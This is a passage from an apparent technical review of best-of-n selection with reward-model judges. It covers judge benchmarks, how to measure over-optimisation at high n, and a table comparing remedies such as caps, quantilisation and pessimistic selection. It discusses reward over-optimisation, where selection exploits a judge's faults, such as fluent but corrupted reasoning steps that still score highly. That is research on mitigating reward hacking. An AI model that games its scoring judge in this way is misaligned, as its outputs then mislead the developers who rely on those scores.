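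Benchmarks for judges have begun to address selection more directly. Gui and colleagues list several, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, which test what judges do poorly and whether they have biases, such as a preference for certain styles. RewardBench 2 relates a judge's accuracy across several skills to how well it works in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning. PPE tests which measurements of a judge predict the quality of a model trained with it. Its collection of marked answers supplied the 65 pairings. PRM-BiasBench alters the steps of written reasoning and shows that fluent but corrupted steps can still score highly.

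A benchmark that compares a few answers per prompt contains too few from the top of a judge's ranking to measure the faults there. The direct test is to draw a large pool of answers from the base model the developer intends to use, score them all with the judge, and label the highest-scoring ones. In a pool of 1,000 answers, more than 99% of best-of-100 winners come from the top 50, so labelling those 50 is enough to estimate V(100) for that pool to within one percentage point when each answer is either right or wrong. The result applies only to that combination of judge, base model and type of prompt.

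### Comparing the methods

The published gains aren't directly comparable because the studies measured them against different baselines. For each method, the table lists the settings a developer must choose, the main extra resource it requires, and the baseline used in the experiments above.

| Method | Settings | Extra cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cap | n | A labelled pool | Best-of-32 |
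| Soft best-of-n | λ | None | Best-of-n at the same n |
| Quantilisation | Fraction kept | More samples | None (theory only) |
| Pessimistic algorithm | β | Around 1/β samples | Best-of-8,192 |
| Best-of-Tails | λ, κ₀ and K | At least 50 samples | Three other rules at the same n |
| Caution | λ | About one more scoring per answer | Judge alone, at its peak and at n = 512 |
| SLOP | One weight per judge | One scoring per judge | Best-performing best-of-n |

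A method that beats best-of-n at an n well past its peak may be no better than a cap. A fair test would therefore give every method, including best-of-n, the same labelled prompts for choosing its settings and then measure true value on other prompts. Gui and colleagues did this for their cap and for soft selection by rank, and found no clear difference. They left out Best-of-Tails because their data lacked a known maximum score, and the pessimistic algorithm because it lacked the base model's probabilities. (As published, the pessimistic algorithm uses only the judge's scores, so they could probably have included it by taking the highest score in each pool as the maximum.)

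The choice of judge also affects how useful a remedy appears. Huang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Hsu and colleagues all included OASST, a small judge that over-optimises readily. On school arithmetic with Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic algorithm scored 6.5 points higher than best-of-8,192 when OASST was the judge, but 0.7 points lower when the judge was ArmoRM, the largest of the four. Both differences are percentages of the base model's accuracy. A developer who has a good judge and draws a moderate number of samples may have little over-optimisation to remove.

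Methods such as caution and Best-of-Tails compute their corrections without labels, but developers still need some labels to choose the settings or to check that the method helps. They could instead use those labels to train a better judge, and none of the experiments described here compares a new selection rule with that alternative.
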